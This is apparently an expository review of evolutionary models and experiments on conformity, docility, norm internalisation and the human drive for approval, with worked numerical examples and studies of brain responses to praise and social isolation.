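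Eriksson, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Points in Current Theory of Conformist Social Learning*, disagree that selection favours conformity so widely. They find that conformist and random copying usually coexist, and that individuals' ability to judge the available behaviours matters more. They see neither strong evidence for a general conformist bias nor a strong theoretical reason to expect one. Conformity can also make a helpful invention rarer when few people use it. Under the formula, if 10% of people use the invention and D = 0.5, conformity alone cuts its share to 6.4% in the next generation.

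Later models of changing environments mostly favour moderate conformity, according to a review in Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*. In one of these models, conformity grew stronger during each stable period, until the population could no longer adapt to the next change and tended towards extinction. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, add that conformity helps only if the same behaviour is best for the learner and for the people it observes, so someone who cannot digest milk would not benefit from copying milk drinkers.

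D can also be negative, meaning that people avoid what is common. When each person observes three others, this anticonformity leads to an even split between two behaviours. With larger samples, so many people can abandon the popular behaviour that the other one becomes popular in turn. *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* (Denton, Ram and colleagues, 2020) found that strong anticonformity can produce endless cycles or chaos, and that conformity does not always keep groups different when people migrate between them.

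Most of these models allow only two behaviours. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2022) allows any number, and a behaviour can then spread to everyone without starting as the majority. If three behaviours begin at 40%, 30% and 30%, conformity eventually makes the first universal.

Opinions on a spectrum are harder to model because the average opinion may be one that nobody holds, as in a town split between two extremes. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, propose that conformists move towards clusters of common opinions instead. This model fits data on human decisions better than averaging does under many conditions.

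These models therefore support the idea that people tend to follow the majority unless they know better themselves. They give weaker support to Henrich and Boyd's view that conformity is nearly at full strength.

### A tax on being teachable

Besides copying what others do, people also follow what others tell them to do. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that this readiness to accept social guidance, which he called "docility", could make altruism evolve. In his account, docile people benefit by learning skills they could not have worked out alone and "proper behaviours", which win them other people's support.

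Suppose that people who are not docile have X children on average, and that docility adds d. Society can include some altruistic acts among the proper behaviours it teaches. These cost a docile person c children and add b to the number that others have, spread at random over the population. If a share p of the population is docile, the average numbers of children are:

docile: X + d − c + bp

not docile: X + bp

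Everyone receives bp, so it cancels out, and docile altruists have d − c more children than the others. Their share of the population grows when d exceeds c. If X = 2, d = 0.5, c = 0.2, b = 0.6 and half the population is docile, docile people have 2.6 children and the others have 2.3. After one generation, the docile share rises from 50% to 53%. But if society demanded sacrifices that raised c to 0.6, docile people would have 0.1 fewer children than the others, and their share would fall.

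Simon compares this altruism to a tax that society imposes on the benefits of docility. The best rate is low when few people are docile and rises as docility spreads. If a share p of people are docile, they get back only that share of the benefits their sacrifices produce. More sacrifice therefore helps them as a group only if each unit they give up produces more than 1/p units of benefit. That is more than five units if a fifth of people are docile, and more than two if half are.

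The mechanism does not require relatives, repeated meetings or reputations. It still meets the general condition that altruists must receive more than others do, because only docile people take in what society teaches. Simon uses it to explain why people vote. A single vote almost never changes an election, so self-interest explains turnout poorly, but a society that teaches voting as proper behaviour can get people to vote while barely reducing their fitness.

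One objection is that selection should favour people who accept useful advice and reject the rest. In the example, someone who did this perfectly would have 2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 children. Such people would outcompete docile altruists, and altruism would disappear.

Simon replies that human rationality is too limited for people to work out how each thing they learn will affect their fitness. Many believe that less cholesterol would be good for them, though they have not reviewed the medical evidence and would not be able to. Checking everything would also lose much of the benefit of being taught.

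Even a fairly good sceptic may gain nothing. Suppose a sceptic avoids half of the harmful demands and so has 0.1 more children on average. If the same suspicion leads them to reject a fifth of the useful guidance, they lose that 0.1 again. They also lose the time they spend checking.

This reply works best for advice with slow or hidden effects. The critical learners who escape Rogers's paradox can easily find out whether a behaviour works, but nobody can test advice about heart disease that way. The reply is weaker when the sacrifice is obvious, as when neighbours ask a farmer for half the harvest.

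Simon explains such cases by guilt and shame, which can make people follow a rule even when they see that it harms them. He also thinks there are limits to how well people can fake proper behaviour. But he accepts that guilt and shame may be genetically independent of docility. If they are, selection could weaken them while leaving people just as teachable, so they would need a separate explanation.

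Simon's argument also depends on society giving good advice. *Simon's Selection Theory* identifies the claim that social organisations know better than individuals as a critical assumption. If what they teach is mostly useless, d (the fitness gained from docility) is small, and docile people can sacrifice little for others before they do worse than people who aren't docile.

Gintis (2004) applies the same idea to norm internalisation. In his model, one gene controls the capacity to internalise norms. Selection can make this capacity spread and persist if internalised norms generally raise fitness. Altruistic norms, which lower the fitness of those who follow them, can then "hitchhike" on those that raise it.

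Docility is closer to doing what others want than conformity is, because docile people tend to learn what they think others want them to learn. They can also learn from a single parent or teacher, whatever the majority does. Simon considers this an advantage over conformist transmission in explaining altruism. He argues that if people differed genetically in how much they conformed, selection would favour those who rejected costly customs.

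### Others may know better, or others may mind

Rogers's snerdwumps and Henrich and Boyd's agents copy others to learn which behaviour suits their environment. Their success depends on that fit, and no agent in either model minds what another does, so they would gain just as much by copying in secret. These models can explain why an agent pays attention to what others do, but not why it would care what they think.

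Normative conformity requires that others treat people differently for following or breaking a norm. Among the Ache, for example, teenage boys who join a successful hunt receive an adult's share of the meat, while those who stay behind may get nothing. Manning and colleagues compare this kind of reinforcement with copying the majority, in groups whose members all slightly prefer some behaviours over others. Reinforcement readily maintains arbitrary customs against such a preference, but copying alone seldom does unless the tendency to copy is very strong. If they are right, many of the differences between human groups are due more to reinforcement than to copying.

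Simon's model covers both kinds of conformity. Learning skills from others is informational, while learning proper behaviours is normative, because these "often secure supportive responses from others". The model counts both in the benefit d, so whether d > c holds doesn't depend on which contributes more. If nearly all the benefit came from skills, selection could produce people who learned very well from others but were indifferent to their approval.

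How people respond to a change in circumstances can reveal their reasons. A newcomer who took the stairs because the lift seemed slow will use the lift once it is repaired, while one who was afraid of looking lazy will wait to use it until the office is empty.

Similar behaviour across a group does not by itself show that its members copy one another. *The illusion of conformity* models animals that each learn by trial and error how much to explore. When standing out is a disadvantage, for instance because predators notice the odd one out, the animals can become alike without any copying.

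Some models assume a normative motive to conform. In *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, people get a psychological benefit equal to α times the share of their social partners who hold the same worldview. If 80% hold one view and people meet at random, its holders get 0.8α and the minority get 0.2α. The minority view then spreads only if it brings more than 0.6α in extra material payoff.

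This benefit is much like the approval term in an agent's reward, but α is the same for everyone, and worldviews spread according to material and psychological benefits combined. We therefore cannot tell from the model whether people with a positive α would leave more offspring than people with an α of zero.

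## Why would approval be wanted for its own sake and not only as a means?

Approval can bring an agent food, allies and instruction, but it is harder to explain why an agent would want approval when it brings none of these. In the food-sharing example, the approval-driven agent (w = 2) does as well as the calculating one while its neighbours give food in return. When they stop, it keeps giving and ends each round with two portions instead of three. If nobody can see an agent's motives, an agent that planned perfectly could never gain from having an approval drive and would sometimes do worse.

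Most people seem to care about approval even when it brings them nothing. Either they plan too badly to work out when approval would benefit them, or wanting it for its own sake gets them something that such calculation cannot.

### The limits of planning

Byrnes points out that people and animals want many things for their own sake that a perfect planner would pursue only as means, such as playing, satisfying curiosity and avoiding injury. A perfect planner would protect its hands because it will need them next week. In humans, this kind of reasoning is too weak to keep them safe. People who cannot feel pain, because of leprosy or a rare condition present from birth, are often careless about injuries even when they know the damage will cause them problems later.

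Byrnes thinks that an approval drive makes people protect their reputations without having to work out the benefits, much as pain makes them protect their hands. In a small band, people who like someone will want that person to stay and will tend to go along with that person's plans. Someone who sought approval only to get these benefits would often not think of them, or not bother.

Suppose a person gets ten chances to please others. Eight would eventually raise the person's fitness by 1 each, and two would lower it by 1 each. A perfect planner takes only the eight good chances and gains 8. Someone who simply wants to please takes all ten and gains 6. A planner who notices and acts on only half of the good chances gains 4. Wanting to please therefore beats planning for anyone who would miss more than a quarter of the good chances. If only six of the ten chances were good, wanting to please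 would gain just 2, and a planner who caught a third of the good ones would do as well.

Learning could in principle make an agent want approval for its own sake, because agents come to value whatever regularly leads to reward. But others may return a favour only months later, which makes the connection hard to learn, so the desire for approval might develop slowly or not at all. Byrnes also expects approval to affect behaviour less if it influences an agent only through planning or learned associations.

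The built-in penalty for thirst solved a similar problem for Singh and colleagues' simulated animals. In another experiment by the same group, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of each animal's life. The best reward functions still rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the animals already knew how to open them when food arrived. Children may be in the same position, since a good reputation is worth little to a four-year-old but takes years to learn how to earn. Byrnes notes that people plan worst when they are young and still learning. He limits the argument to humans and does not expect it to hold for artificial general intelligence.

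A related argument is that generosity guards against wrongly assuming you won't meet someone again. Suppose someone can save 1 by cheating a stranger, but if they meet again, honesty would have led to ten more exchanges worth 2 each. On average, cheating then loses more than it gains unless the chance of meeting again is below 5%. Andrew Delton and colleagues proposed in 2011 that selection therefore favoured generosity even in encounters that seem unlikely to be repeated. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, object that this assumes a population of tit-for-tat players, and that such reciprocity quickly collapses in larger groups. The argument also explains generous behaviour better than it explains a generous motive, because a selfish person who planned well could make the same calculation and act just as generously.

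### Benefits that nobody can see

Even an excellent planner can only consider the consequences it knows about. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that many norms have benefits that the people who follow them can't see. One of his examples is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan families in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but leaves enough cyanide to cause illness years later. A calculating cook would drop the extra steps, save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, while a cook who wanted her elders' approval would keep them.

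Byrnes gives this as another reason an approval drive would have been adaptive. It resembles Simon's argument for docility, except that wanting approval also makes people willing to do the work once they have learned how.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2003) addresses the puzzle about calculators. He starts from the fact that animals pursue their evolved goals rather than fitness itself, and those goals suit only the environment that shaped them. Human culture changed much faster than genes could, so people's inborn goals often misled them. The capacity to internalise norms let each generation acquire goals that suited its circumstances. People without this capacity could copy those who had it, but Gintis argues that they fail to do so "not because they cannot, but because they do not want to".

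In his model, the capacity to internalise reduces fitness by a share u, and a useful norm raises it by a share t. Once everyone has both the gene and the norm, they persist if

(1 + t)(1 − u) > 1

If u is 5% and t is 20%, the product is 1.14 and internalisation is stable. It is much harder for internalisation to spread when it is rare, because a carrier usually has children with someone who lacks both the gene and the norm. Only half of the children inherit the gene, and only half of those learn the norm from their parents. The product must then exceed 2, so with u at 5% the norm would have to more than double fitness. Gintis suggests that internalisation could still spread if carriers tended to marry each other, if parents passed on the norm more often than its absence, or if the capacity had other uses.

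The model also allows a norm of altruism that lowers fitness by a share s. The norm lasts if s is smaller than γ, the strength with which people other than parents teach it. Gintis expects this condition to hold because altruism usually lowers fitness only slightly and human societies put great effort into teaching through ritual, gossip and schooling.

Hidden benefits explain obedience best when its costs are also hard to judge. Odouard and colleagues point out that the costs of going to war or of leaving a neighbour's goods alone are obvious. They find it implausible that people would copy such behaviour indiscriminately just because copying is useful elsewhere.

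### Being seen to care

The puzzle assumed that nobody can see an agent's motives. If others can see them, they know that a calculating agent will cheat whenever it safely can, so they can't trust its promises in those situations. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions such as guilt solve this problem. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a good partner even for deals that nobody can enforce, and others will choose such people if they can recognise them.

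Suppose two people consider a joint venture. If both are honest, each gains 2. A cheat gains 3 from an honest partner, who loses 1. Honest people can avoid cheats by checking a partner's character, which reduces their own payoff by 0.2. If d is the share of cheats, an honest person's average payoff is

without checking: 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

with checking: 2(1 − d) − 0.2 = 1.8 − 2d

Checking is worthwhile only if d, the share of cheats, is above 0.2. Cheats spread while their share is below that, because nobody checks. Once it is higher, honest people check, cheats find no partners and their share falls. The population therefore settles at about 80% honest people and 20% cheats. In this example, the share of cheats always settles at the payoff a person gives up to check, so it would be 2% if checking took only 0.02.

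It is hard to tell whether someone has a conscience, though. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993 that students who had talked for half an hour could predict one another's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance, but far from perfectly. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* accepts that people would rationally prefer partners who find sharing meat and honey rewarding in itself. It adds that anyone can claim such a motive, so the claim is credible only with a costly signal. If people did find reliable signals, displays of trustworthiness and the preference for trustworthy partners could have strengthened each other, as in runaway social selection.

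Frank's argument explains an honest conscience better than it explains a wish for approval. An agent that wants only approval will cheat when it is sure nobody will find out, so honest people should avoid it. A visible wish to please may also attract exploitative partners, because an agent with w = 2 keeps giving after it stops getting anything back. The wish reassures a partner only if the thought of disapproval hurts enough to stop the agent from cheating in private.

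### Which preferences survive?

Economists have turned these ideas into a general theory called preference evolution. An agent's preferences determine its actions, its actions determine its material payoff, and its payoff determines how many copies of those preferences the next generation contains. Preferences can differ from payoffs, just as a reward function can differ from fitness.

In a 2007 model by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yılankaya, agents meet at random. If they can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if no other outcome would give them a higher average payoff. If they can't, each agent in a stable outcome must be doing what is materially best for itself, given what the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, agents who can see preferences can choose to help only those who share theirs. Each gains 2 when two such agents meet, and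 they lose nothing to selfish ones. When preferences are hidden, they can't tell whom to help, so selfish agents do better.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that unselfish preferences can survive even when they are invisible, provided that similar agents tend to meet. Their agent puts weight 1 − κ on its actual payoff and weight κ on the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does. Helping changes the actual payoff by −c. If both helped, each would gain b − c. The agent therefore values helping at

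(1 − κ)(−c) + κ(b − c) = κb − c

and helps when κb exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this means that κ must be above 1/3.

The assortativity σ is the extra chance that a helper has of meeting another helper. A rare helper in a selfish population loses c in every encounter and receives b in a share σ of them, so it gains σb − c on average. The agent's own calculation has the same form, with κ in place of σ, so an agent with κ = σ helps exactly when helping raises its fitness. If σ is 0.2, an agent with κ = 0.5 helps too readily and loses 0.4 per encounter in the example. An agent with κ = 0 would miss chances to raise its fitness by helping in games where b is more than five times c. Across many different games, selection favours κ = σ. Among siblings σ is 1/2, which gives Hamilton's rule, and with random meetings it is zero, which gives pure selfishness.

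Alger and Weibull's agent has a kind of moral concern, but it does not care what anyone thinks of it. It would not burn its food to satisfy a pointless custom unless others fined it for refusing, because everyone would be worse off if everyone burned their food. An approval-driven agent would burn the food for praise alone. Research on preference evolution shows how selection can favour an unselfish motive, but the best-known result produces this moral concern rather than a wish to please.

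### A conscience that evolves

The most direct attempt to show how people came to want to follow norms is a family of simulations in which the strength of that wish can evolve. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, introduced the basic model. Agents live in groups and repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a joint effort and whether to punish members who don't contribute. Each agent tries to maximise

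utility = (1 − η) × material payoff + η × (v_x·x + v_y·y)

Here x is 1 if the agent contributes and y is 1 if it punishes. The norm places values v_x and v_y on contributing and punishing. The weight η is an inherited trait between 0 and 1. An agent with η = 0 cares only about its payoff, and an agent with η = 1 cares only about the norm.

At the start, agents care little about following the norm: η, which measures how much they care, is at most 0.05. In every round, some agents reconsider and choose whatever would have been best given what the others did in the previous round. At the end of a generation, groups that contributed more leave more descendant groups. Within each group, agents with higher material payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit η with small mutations. Half of the offspring then move to other groups. The satisfaction of following a norm adds nothing to an agent's fitness,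 so η can rise only through its effects on behaviour.

In the earlier group of ten, a contributor lost 0.7 on balance. If v_x = 1, an agent contributes without any threat of punishment when its weight η exceeds 0.7(1 − η), which means an η above 0.41. Punishing requires a smaller η. If fining a shirker takes 0.05 from the punisher and v_y = 1, an agent needs an η of 0.05 to fine a lone shirker and 0.31 to fine nine. If each fine takes 0.2 from the shirker, four punishers are enough to make even an agent with η = 0 contribute.

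Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily, and affected behaviour more, when the norm promoted punishing free-riders. Norms that promoted only contributing did not work well. Most agents usually came to internalise the norm to an intermediate degree (η), but some populations included a few "oversocialized" agents who made extreme sacrifices for the group and "undersocialized" agents who ignored norms completely.

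Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated the simulation with 121 combinations of v_x and v_y, using groups of 16 and running each simulation for 30,000 generations. When the norm valued punishing sufficiently more than contributing, η settled between 0.2 and 0.4, more than 80% of agents contributed, and between 30% and 50% punished. But when v_x was 1 and v_y was 0.5, only about 3% contributed. Kido and Takezawa suggest that a strong norm of contributing exposes agents who internalise it to free-riders, so selection removes those agents.

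In one typical run, η rose for about 1,200 generations before cooperation took off. Groups then began to differ sharply, and cooperation spread through the population within roughly a hundred generations. The agents had divided into vigilantes, who had strongly internalised the norm of punishing, and selfish agents. Much of the cooperation came from the selfish agents, who did not care about the norm at all but contributed because the vigilantes were there.

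Selection within groups always works against η in these simulations, so the result depends on competition between groups. Kido and Takezawa's groups exchanged half their members every generation and stayed genetically similar, but they behaved very differently from one another because a few more punishers could change which behavior was advantageous for everyone else. This answers Wrangham's objection about genetic similarity, but not his point that hunter-gatherer groups rarely die out, since the simulations replace whole groups in every generation.

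Krasnow and colleagues, who explain cooperation without group selection, write that any organism probably saves effort by default when it has nothing to gain. If punishment alone makes contributing worthwhile, agents don't need a conscience to contribute.

### When nobody is watching

In the 2017 model, punishers can catch every free-rider. A conscience should matter most when they can't, the case Odouard and colleagues studied. In each round, an agent knows its probability of being seen, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1, so about half of all actions go unseen. Agents caught defecting get no share of the group's benefits. Selfish agents can therefore cooperate when they are likely to be seen and defect otherwise. Norm internalisers do whatever most of their group does, even if it lowers their own fitness.

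Internalisers and cooperators were both rare at the start, and Odouard and colleagues gave internalisation no other advantages, such as better learning. They used two quite different simulations to check that the result did not depend on details. In both, internalisers remained a minority, and their average share ranged from almost none to a third of the population.

This small minority still raised cooperation substantially, and its effect was strongest when it made up about a tenth of the population. Groups with many internalisers tended towards either very high or very low cooperation, which increased the differences between groups that competition could act on. Internalisers also helped to start cooperation when it was very rare and made periods of high cooperation last longer. Most of the increase came from other agents. Internalisers did not necessarily cooperate more than other agents,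 because they also defected when they were in a group of defectors.

These simulations explain how a few people with a conscience could change a society, but not why nearly everyone seems to have one. If internalisation is as common among humans as it appears, it probably had advantages that Odouard and colleagues deliberately left out, such as the hidden benefits of norms or the trust of potential partners.

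### Rank, conformity and guilt

Later models change one part of the set-up at a time. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, replaced punishment with fights. After each joint effort, agents fight over its proceeds. The one with the higher rank wins 90% of the time, takes the loser's share and rises further, while the loser falls. Low-ranked agents expect to be robbed, so they give less weight to material payoffs:

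utility = (1 − η) × F(r) × material payoff + vηx

F(r) rises from near 0 to near 1 as rank r increases. All agents began with the same rank and with η at or below 0.05.

When rank had no limits, early winners kept winning. In groups of eight, the lower half contributed out of self-interest, hoping to keep some of the proceeds, and the upper half lived off their contributions. Hardly any internalisation evolved, because the agents who might have benefited from it almost never reproduced.

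Once rank was limited to between 0 and 8, 70% to 90% of agents contributed, and η rose to about 0.4. An agent's rank could change quickly, so most agents spent some time at the bottom. F(r) is 0.5 at the lowest rank and 0.98 at the highest. If contributing brings a net loss of 0.7 and v = 1, an agent at the bottom contributes when η is above 0.26, while one at the top contributes when η is above 0.41. High rank also brought little lasting advantage, so agents with a higher η reproduced about as often as others.

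Internalisation was weaker in groups of 24. In a version where rank faded over time, faster fading increased internalisation in groups of eight but reduced it in groups of 24. Lozano and colleagues suggest that the shifting hierarchy replaced punishment, which stopped working in large groups once either side was about equally likely to win a fight. Competition therefore led to exploitation when the same agents always won, rather than the internalised norms it produced when anyone might lose.

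Kido and Takezawa added a second inherited weight, on doing what most of the group does. When this weight started near zero, it stayed there. Conformity gives an agent no advantage in a social dilemma, because an agent that copies the majority either joins the defectors or gives up the chance to exploit cooperators. But conformity may have evolved earlier for other reasons, such as learning which foods are safe, and then affected cooperation. Biologists call this exaptation. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they helped them fly.

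To represent this, Kido and Takezawa started some simulations with an average conformity weight of 0.3. Cooperation then evolved under many more norms. With v_x = 1 and v_y = 0.5, more than 70% contributed, compared with 3% before. Even a norm that gave no value to contributing or punishing led to about 60% cooperation.

Many of these populations changed from one kind of cooperation to another. In one run, conformity alone kept cooperation going for the first 300 generations, with few punishers. Cooperation then fell to about half, vigilantes spread, and by the 2,500th generation punishment had almost entirely replaced conformity. Conformity had kept groups different from one another for long enough that selection could favour internalised punishment.

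The result depends on Kido and Takezawa's agents starting life with random behaviour. When agents inherited their parents' behaviour instead, conformity kept groups defecting, so cooperation could not start.

Akçay and Van Cleve (2021), in *Internalizing Cooperative Norms in Group-Structured Populations*, treat conscience as guilt, an internal punishment for falling short of a cooperative norm. They let the norm and the motive to follow it evolve together, and ask how the outcome depends on the way guilt grows as people fall further short. Internalisation can evolve without outside punishment if guilt eventually levels off. If guilt keeps escalating, internalisation needs outside punishment to evolve, but it then produces stronger norms and more cooperation.

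Guilt that levels off makes small lapses as hard to justify as large ones, while escalating guilt prevents only large ones. Suppose the norm is to give ten baskets of grain, and a person saves 0.7 for each basket withheld. If guilt is 0.1 times the square of the shortfall, the first missing basket adds only 0.1 of guilt, so the person withholds three or four. If the first missing basket adds 5 and total guilt levels off at 10, the person does best by giving all ten.

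### From norms to approval

In all of these models, an agent gets satisfaction from following a norm, whether or not anyone knows. This is norm internalisation, which is different from a drive for approval. For example, an agent with η = 0.5 and w = 0 would keep a promise to a dead friend even though it doesn't care about its reputation.

Economists and biologists call models of this kind norm-utility models, because they add the value of following norms to material payoffs. Some of them include approval. In an early example by the economist George Akerlof, breaking a norm damages a person's reputation in proportion to the number of people who believe in the norm, so people may follow a costly norm that they privately reject (described in Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024, *Modelling social norms*). *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets,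 2021) gives separate weights to a person's own sense of what is right, disapproval by peers, conformity and the demands of an authority. A person's sense of what is right can shift within a lifetime towards what they and their peers do.

But neither Akerlof nor Gavrilets lets the weight on approval evolve. Each person has a fixed weight, just as everyone in the model of worldviews had the same α. The simulations therefore show how selection might produce an internal motive to follow norms, but they assume the motive to please others.

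The two motives may still be connected. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, agents inherit a weight on a norm, and the norm stays the same for thousands of generations. Human norms vary from one village to the next, so no gene could specify them. A child who finds approval rewarding can learn the local norms from praise and blame, and may later follow them when no one is watching. Selection could then favour an approval drive because it helps children learn which norms to follow, which a general capacity for norms leaves open. This extension of the models is plausible, but showing that it works would take a simulation in which η and w both evolve.

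All of this also assumes that people inherit such weights genetically. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes a cultural-evolutionary alternative to the theory that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for norms. *An evolutionary account of guilt* similarly treats guilt as a product of enculturation instead of a biological adaptation. If these accounts are right, competition could still have shaped these motives by favouring some ways of raising children over others.

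### People who don't seem to care

Some people seem to lack an approval drive, which we might not expect if the drive was so useful. Psychologists call these people sociopaths. They seem to feel little guilt and, like the calculating agent, to care about others' opinions mainly as a means. Gintis notes that they often imitate empathy and helpfulness for as long as it suits them.

Linda Mealey, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 1995 that selection maintains sociopathy because it is advantageous when rare. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's fitness depends on how common it is. The joint-venture example works this way, because cheats prosper only until they are common enough to make people wary.

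Byrnes is mildly sceptical of the theory and has seen no good evidence for it. His main objection is that people learn the character of anyone they live and work with for years, even if they aren't on their guard. In the example, the share of cheats equals the effort that checking takes. In a band where people have known each other since childhood, checking takes almost no effort, so almost no cheats should survive. The theory is more plausible if sociopaths could move between bands faster than their reputations spread, but a stranger without allies would have had a hard time in the Pleistocene.

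He also observes that sociopathy is roughly as common as schizophrenia and profound autism, which seem very unlikely to have helped hunter-gatherers. A trait's rarity is therefore not evidence that selection keeps it at a frequency where it is advantageous. He prefers the explanation that selection maintains variation in many separate personality traits, such as boldness or sensitivity to others. Each trait is useful in moderation, but a child occasionally inherits an extreme combination that reduces fitness.

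The simulations of norm internalisation give Mealey's theory some support, because norm-followers and selfish agents often coexist at the end. But the selfish agents in Kido and Takezawa's populations mostly contribute, because vigilantes would punish them if they didn't. That makes them more like someone who pays taxes only for fear of a fine than like a con artist.

The two explanations predict different numbers of surviving children for sociopaths. If frequency-dependent selection maintains sociopathy, sociopaths should on average have had as many as other people, and more whenever sociopaths became unusually rare. They should have had fewer if Byrnes is right. Birth records from modern countries could not settle this, because contraception, prisons and cities full of strangers have changed the consequences of sociopathic behavior.

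Sociopaths are also an imperfect test of what happens when an approval drive is missing. Many are lazy and impulsive, which Byrnes attributes to chronically low physiological arousal that leaves them bored and looking for thrills. If he is right, these traits are not evidence that people need social drives to plan and work. A person who lacked only the wish for approval, and was otherwise patient and hard-working, might do considerably better.

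## Is approval part of human reward, and is that inherited or learned?

We can't tell from the models in the last section whether real people have an approval drive, meaning that w, the weight a person puts on others' approval in the earlier formula, is above zero. If people do have one, they might inherit it or learn it. A baby might like approval from birth, as it likes sweetness, or come to like it because smiling adults tend to bring milk.

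### Praise, money and company

Winning money activates the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps process rewards. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2008) investigated whether a good reputation does the same. The researchers scanned 19 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants gambled for money in one task and read what strangers supposedly thought of them in another. Flattering descriptions strongly activated areas of the striatum that overlapped with those activated by money.

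People also seem to respond to praise of themselves in particular, some more than others. In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, the difference between how strongly a person's nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum) responded to praise of themselves and to praise of others predicted how much they used social media.

Praise is probably rewarding, but we can't determine from the comparison with money whether people inherit a liking for praise. The striatum also responds to money, which people learn to value for what it buys.

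Hunger is a better comparison because nobody has to learn it. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (2020), Tomova, Wang and colleagues had 40 sociable adults spend ten hours alone, without email, social media or fiction. On another day, they fasted for ten hours. After isolation, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than before. Craving for company averaged 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with 80 for food after fasting.

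The participants then lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of food, flowers and people enjoying themselves together. Tomova and colleagues focused on a part of the midbrain where many neurons release dopamine, a chemical involved in craving. Across this whole region, pictures of food produced a stronger response after fasting than after isolation, but pictures of company did not produce a reliably stronger response after isolation than after fasting. They did so only in the parts that had responded most to novelty and the chance of winning money in a separate task. The response to company was also not significantly stronger after isolation than on an ordinary day. The participants clearly missed other people, but the evidence that their brains responded to isolation as they do to hunger is mixed.

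Experiments on mice give stronger evidence that evolution can build in a social drive. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from the siblings they lived with. The longer a mouse had been alone, up to five days, the more time it spent with its cagemate when they met again. An hour together was enough to satisfy its need for company. All six strains of mice sought more contact after isolation, but some much more than others, which suggests that genes affect the strength of the need.

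Liu and colleagues traced this need to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that also regulates hunger and thirst. One group of neurons there was active while a mouse was alone, and another became active when it had company. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more company. They also avoided a chamber in which the light came on, so the neurons' activity seems to be unpleasant. Switching these neurons off made isolated mice less eager for company.

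The mice needed touch to satisfy their need for company. Genes can build a sensor for touch fairly directly, but no sense organ detects another animal's approval. Company and approval are also different things to want, since a person can have either without the other. A novelist alone with a good review, for example, has approval without company. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes attributes loneliness and the wish for approval to separate brain circuits.

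### Disagreeing with a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each participant answered after several actors, posing as other participants, had all given the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in 2023 and found an error rate of 33%. The rate fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers.

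The right answer was easy to see, so many of these people probably conformed to avoid standing out. But someone who cared about others' opinions only as a means to something else might also conform, to avoid an awkward conversation afterwards. Franzen and Mader also measured their participants' need for approval and found no convincing link between it and how often they conformed.

Later experiments studied conformity without an audience. Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, scanned people while they rated the attractiveness of faces and then saw how a group had supposedly rated each one. When participants later rated the faces again, their ratings had moved towards the group's. Disagreement with the group had produced something like a prediction error, the signal a learning system uses when an outcome is better or worse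 than expected. *The neuroscience of social conformity* summarises the result as a rise in activity in the rostral cingulate zone, a frontal area involved in noticing conflict, and a fall in the nucleus accumbens. The larger these changes were, the more people conformed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2012), in *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task*, recorded brain potentials while people judged lines and also found a larger conflict signal when people went on to change their answers.

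*Downregulation of the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex Prevents Social Conformity* (Klucharev, Munneke and colleagues, 2011) temporarily suppressed this frontal activity to test whether it helps cause conformity. Forty-nine young women rated 222 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, a participant saw what was supposedly the average rating from 200 students at a Dutch university. A computer had made up this average, and two thirds of the time it was two or three points higher or lower than her own rating. Twenty minutes later, the women unexpectedly had to rate the faces again, without seeing the group's opinion.

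Just before the first ratings, each woman received 40 seconds of magnetic pulses. Some received them over the frontal area, others over a different area, and the rest at a strength too low to have much effect. Those who received the pulses over the frontal area moved their ratings towards the group's by 0.20 to 0.24 points on average, compared with 0.33 to 0.38 for the other women.

Some of this apparent conformity may be a statistical artefact. Someone who gives a face the top rating can only see a lower group rating, and would probably have rated the face lower the second time anyway. But that would affect all three groups of participants equally, so it can't explain the effect of the pulses. The frontal area seems to contribute to conformity, but it also helps people notice their own errors in tasks that don't involve other people. The women may have disliked disagreeing with the group,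 or their brains may have registered the difference as a mistake to correct.

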